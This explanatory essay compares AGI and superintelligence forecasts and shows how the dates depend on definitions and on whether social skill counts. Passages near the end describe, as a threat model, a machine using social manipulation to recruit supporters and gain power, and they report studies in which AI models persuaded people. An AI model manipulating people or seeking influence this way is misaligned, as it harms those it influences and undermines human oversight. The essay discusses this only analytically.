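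Adding 28 months to September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the forecast for the first general AI. Superintelligence can't come first, because a machine that matched the best people at everything could build a model Ferrari. Part of the explanation is that adding medians doesn't generally give the median of the total. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability on a wait of more than 117 months, so the median date for superintelligence should be later than January 2030. The questions also attracted different groups, with 357 people forecasting the wait and about 1,900 forecasting general AI. Quoting the two medians side by side still gives the impression that superintelligence comes first.

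The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

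The median expert gives 2050 as the date, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. But these figures are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert considers only 80 per cent likely. Without that condition, the chance is about 40 per cent by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60 per cent by 2065 (0.8 × 0.75), so it would reach 50 per cent in the late 2050s. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, give 2047 on the same condition.

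This definition requires much more social skill than a Turing test, because it covers mainly non-physical jobs, including those of therapists, sales managers and diplomats. But if calming anxious clients makes up only a tenth of a tax adviser's tasks, a machine could be hopeless at it and still qualify in that occupation, though not as a therapist.

In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group, the combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave the same chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply by 2116. AI Impacts told respondents to ignore advantages that come from simply being human, such as being accepted on a jury. The survey therefore includes social skill but leaves out some of the standing people have only because they are human.

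The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, uses a series of milestones. The early ones are the automation of coding and AI research, which take little social skill. The last is superintelligence, which it defines as an AI whose lead over the best people is twice the best people's lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. This definition would be easy to apply to a race. If the median professional takes 11 seconds and the best takes 10, the machine has to take 8. But nobody has a scale for measuring whether one person's lead at comforting the bereaved is twice another's.

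The table shows how much the standards and dates vary.

| Event | Standard | Social element | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | Tests that are easy for a college-educated person | Turing test | September 2027 |
| First general AI (Metaculus) | Tests that at least some people can pass | Two-hour Turing test with difficult questions | November 2030 |
| Superintelligent AI (Metaculus) | The best people in every field | Every social task | 28 months after weakly general AI |
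| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Professionals at the 90th percentile | Most social tasks in non-physical jobs | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Machines do all tasks (AI Impacts) | Human workers | All, except advantages of being human | 2047 |
| Machines do all occupations (AI Impacts) | Human workers | All, except advantages of being human | 2116 |

### Disagreement about words and about progress

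Two people who give different dates for AGI may expect the same machines and disagree only about what to call them. We can check whether this is so by asking both when they expect one specific event, such as a machine passing a two-hour Turing test, and seeing if their answers match.

The two main questions on Metaculus come close to the opposite experiment, since similar numbers of people answered both on the same website. Their medians are 38 months apart, a reasonable estimate of how much the choice between these two definitions changes the date. Forecasters are also very unsure about each event. For the first general AI, the middle half of the probability runs from March 2028 to October 2036, about eight and a half years. This uncertainty about progress is more than twice the gap between the two medians.

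Forecasts can also change a lot while the definition stays the same. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) was July 2032. The copy on Longterm Wiki shows September 2032 in March 2026, and the median moved to November 2030 later that year. The test hadn't become easier, so either people had changed their minds about progress or different people were forecasting.

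Different groups of forecasters also disagree when they use the same definition. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters used Metaculus's definition of AGI. Their median answer was a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2048. By 2026, forecasters on Metaculus were giving a 25 per cent chance by March 2028, twenty years earlier. The superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out, and 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people unusually interested in AI, so there are reasons to trust one group more than the other that don't depend on the meaning of "intelligence".

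Sometimes dates differ only because they are different statistics. On Manifold, where people bet play money, a question with the same title copies the criteria from Metaculus and has shown an expected date of 2036. An expected date is an average, which a few very late forecasts can pull far beyond the median. For example, the forecasts 2029, 2030 and 2060 have a median of 2030 and an average of about 2040.

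The 69-year gap in the AI Impacts survey is the strangest case. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. Perhaps "every task" makes researchers think of puzzles and translations, while "every occupation" makes them think of nurses and head teachers. If so, the gap comes from the wording of the question, and the researchers may have no settled view about either date.

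An agreed definition may not be a useful one. 80,000 Hours considers the Metaculus definition of general AI both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because robotics lags behind, so a machine could do most remote jobs or help with scientific research and still fail to assemble the model Ferrari that the definition requires. It is too loose because a machine could pass all the tests and still be unable to work on a long project or have an original scientific idea. People who want machines for different tasks should therefore look at different dates.

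Forecasters don't seem to have expected the social test to take longest. In October 2025 the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029, about three years before the date that forecasters then gave for general AI. This test is easier than its name suggests. A machine passes if at least half of the judges rate it as more human than at least a fifth of the human competitors. A machine competing with five people could therefore pass even if half of the judges correctly ranked it as the least human, when only a sixth would do so by guessing at random.

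### An example with four abilities

Suppose machines overtake the best humans in mathematics in 2026, research in 2028, planning in 2030 and social skill in 2036. Everyone knows these dates and agrees on them. They can still disagree about when superintelligence arrives:

| Definition of superintelligence | Date |
|---|---|
| Better than the best humans in two of the four | 2028 |
| Better in three of the four | 2030 |
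| Better in all four | 2036 |
| Better in all four, with no agreed test of social skill | No date |

The last row has no date because nobody can say which improvement took machines past the best humans, though machines may be improving at social skill just as quickly as before. A forecaster who still gives a year must be using some test of social skill, and we can ask what it is.

Adding a requirement can never bring the date forward, because a machine that meets all five conditions also meets the first four. But adding a field to the list can bring the date forward if the machine needs to lead in only some of the fields. Suppose we add programming, in which machines overtook the best humans in 2025. Requiring a lead in three of the four fields gave 2030, but requiring a lead in three of the five gives 2028. Critics who think a definition is too easy should therefore check whether it requires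 a lead in all fields or only most before they ask for more fields.

If superintelligence requires every ability to reach some standard, and the dates are uncertain, the forecast can be later than the forecast for any single ability. If mathematics and social skill each have a 50 per cent chance of reaching the standard by 2036, and the two are independent, the chance that both have done so is 25 per cent. With four such abilities it is about 6 per cent. If the same advances drive all four, so that they arrive together or not at all, the chance stays at 50 per cent. A forecaster therefore needs to know how progress in one ability is related to progress in another, which a theory of intelligence should explain, among other things.

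Experts have been bad at predicting even the order in which machines will gain abilities. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists older forecasts that machines would fold laundry as well as the best humans in 2021, beat the top competitors in the Putnam, a famous university mathematics competition, in 2051, and prove theorems worth publishing in top mathematics journals in 2066. Robots did not match the best human launderers in 2021, but ChatGPT has already helped an amateur solve a 60-year-old mathematical problem. Far more people can fold a shirt than can prove a new theorem, but that turned out to be a poor guide to which tasks would be hard for machines.

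### Is fluency evidence of social skill?

If social skill has no agreed test, we might try to infer it from abilities that are easier to test, such as a language model's ability to write fluently about people. Tanya de Villiers-Botha, a philosopher at Stellenbosch University, argues in the book chapter *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) that this inference needs a theory that connects the abilities. Without one, she sees no good reason to assume that a fluent machine can acquire social skill or scientific creativity. She makes the same point about any task in which machines outperform people.

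In people, perceptive writing is a moderately good sign of social skill. A woman who writes perceptive letters has usually spent decades living among other people, and both her letters and her manners draw on that experience. A language model learned to write from text alone, without that experience.

Fluency is some evidence of tact, since AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But a more fluent model may be more tactful than its predecessors and still less tactful than an average person.

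Researchers have tested some social skills directly, so we no longer need to infer them from how well a model writes. AI models changed strangers' opinions in text chats more than debaters and canvassers did, which is much better evidence of persuasiveness than fluent prose. Claudius, the AI in Anthropic's shop, wrote just as fluently but accepted nearly anything its customers told it, so the quality of a model's writing is not a reliable guide to its social skills.

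### Do the largest effects require social skill?

In the example with four abilities, 2028 may matter more than 2036, because from 2028 on machines are better at research than the best scientists, and they can do research on AI. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and such a machine doesn't need social skills.

Automated research could also bring the later dates forward. In 2028 social skill is still eight years away at the old pace. If machines double the pace, it takes four years, and "all four" gives 2032 instead of 2036. Bostrom made a similar argument in his 2014 book. He listed six "superpowers", including technology research, hacking and social manipulation, and argued that a machine good enough at improving its own intelligence could acquire the others.

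Research on social skills, however, may be harder to speed up than research in mathematics. A machine can check a proof in seconds, but finding out whether its advice saved a marriage takes years, no matter how fast the machine is. It could practise on simulated people instead, but success with a simulation may not predict success with real people. For example, o3 persuaded human targets even though it failed to find out what information and preferences a simple program had been given.

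People who think social skill is essential can point out that a machine could have great ability but little influence. A machine that designs an excellent drug still needs people to run the trials, approve the drug and convince patients to take it. De Villiers-Botha observes that problems such as climate change are hard partly because huge numbers of people would have to act against their own short-term interest. Even the best plan for cutting emissions would need governments to adopt it. Bostrom includes social manipulation on his list because a machine that could recruit supporters or win over officials could get help with whatever it couldn't do itself.

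But the machine doesn't have to supply the social skill itself. A company with a brilliant but tactless machine can hire lobbyists and salespeople, and an army can use a weapon without talking to the machine that designed it. Some kinds of damage, such as breaking into a computer network, may not require anyone's cooperation. In these cases the effects depend on who controls the machine, and a test of its social skill would not predict them.

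A machine that does seek influence also needs only some social skills. Persuading an official to sign a contract is much more useful for gaining power than comforting his children. Suppose the 2036 date for social skill is split into three, with machines overtaking the best humans at persuasion in 2027, at resisting manipulation in 2031 and at comforting people in 2036. Someone worried about political propaganda should prepare for 2027. Someone who wants a machine to run a shop should wait until 2031, and a hospice should wait until 2036. None of them learns much from the date when a machine first qualifies as a superintelligence.

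This reasoning supports the view that large effects could come well before superintelligence, if superintelligence includes social skills. It doesn't show that these effects will come soon. Whether machines will do research better than the best scientists in 2028 or in 2058 depends on how fast AI progresses, not on whether the definition includes social skills.

### Would we know that it had arrived?

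Several forecasts depend on someone's judgment of whether a system meets the criteria. In the early version of its question on weakly general AI, Metaculus accepts either a demonstration or a confident and credible statement from the developers. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote. The Loebner Prize is no longer held, so there is no contest to settle whether a system would have won its silver medal.

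The Forecasting Research Institute asks its experts how likely it is that most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. They might not agree until years after it is built. An AI that met the definition in 2040 might not convince most of the panel until 2045 if testing it in every occupation took that long. Impressive demonstrations could also convince the panel before any AI met the definition.

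A forecaster can avoid verdicts of this kind by asking about something easy to observe. Metaculus once asked whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI within 30 days of releasing it. OpenAI did not, and anyone could check this without a theory of intelligence. But the answer is very weak evidence about GPT-5 itself, because the question was about what OpenAI would announce.

Some academics think that human-level AI has already arrived. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article published in *Nature* in February 2026, argued that it has. The article said that general intelligence doesn't require perfection or mastery of every field, since no individual person has either. The essay in The Conversation, which treats human intelligence as collective, rejects the whole comparison. The two sides could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether AI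 has reached human level, because they differ on what the results would have to show. The *Nature* article's argument also doesn't support claims of superintelligence, because falling short in many fields would count against those claims.

Companies can end up negotiating the definition of AGI when money depends on it. OpenAI originally left it to its board to decide when the company had achieved AGI, and its agreement with Microsoft gave Microsoft no rights to such a system. In 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the two companies had also agreed to define AGI financially, as systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

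Each of these rules could give a different date for the same machine. A board that wants to end its partner's rights has a reason to declare AGI early, and the partner has a reason to dispute it. The profit rule is harder to manipulate, but profits depend on rivals and prices as well as on the machine's ability. If three companies built equally capable machines and competed until nobody made a profit, none of the machines would count as AGI under that rule. An independent panel removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but its members would still have to decide what counts as AGI.

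Governments have also begun to use the word. In September 2026 the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. A company can appoint an auditor without deciding whether any of its machines is superintelligent. To enforce a law banning superintelligence, however, a court would have to decide whether a particular machine was superintelligent.
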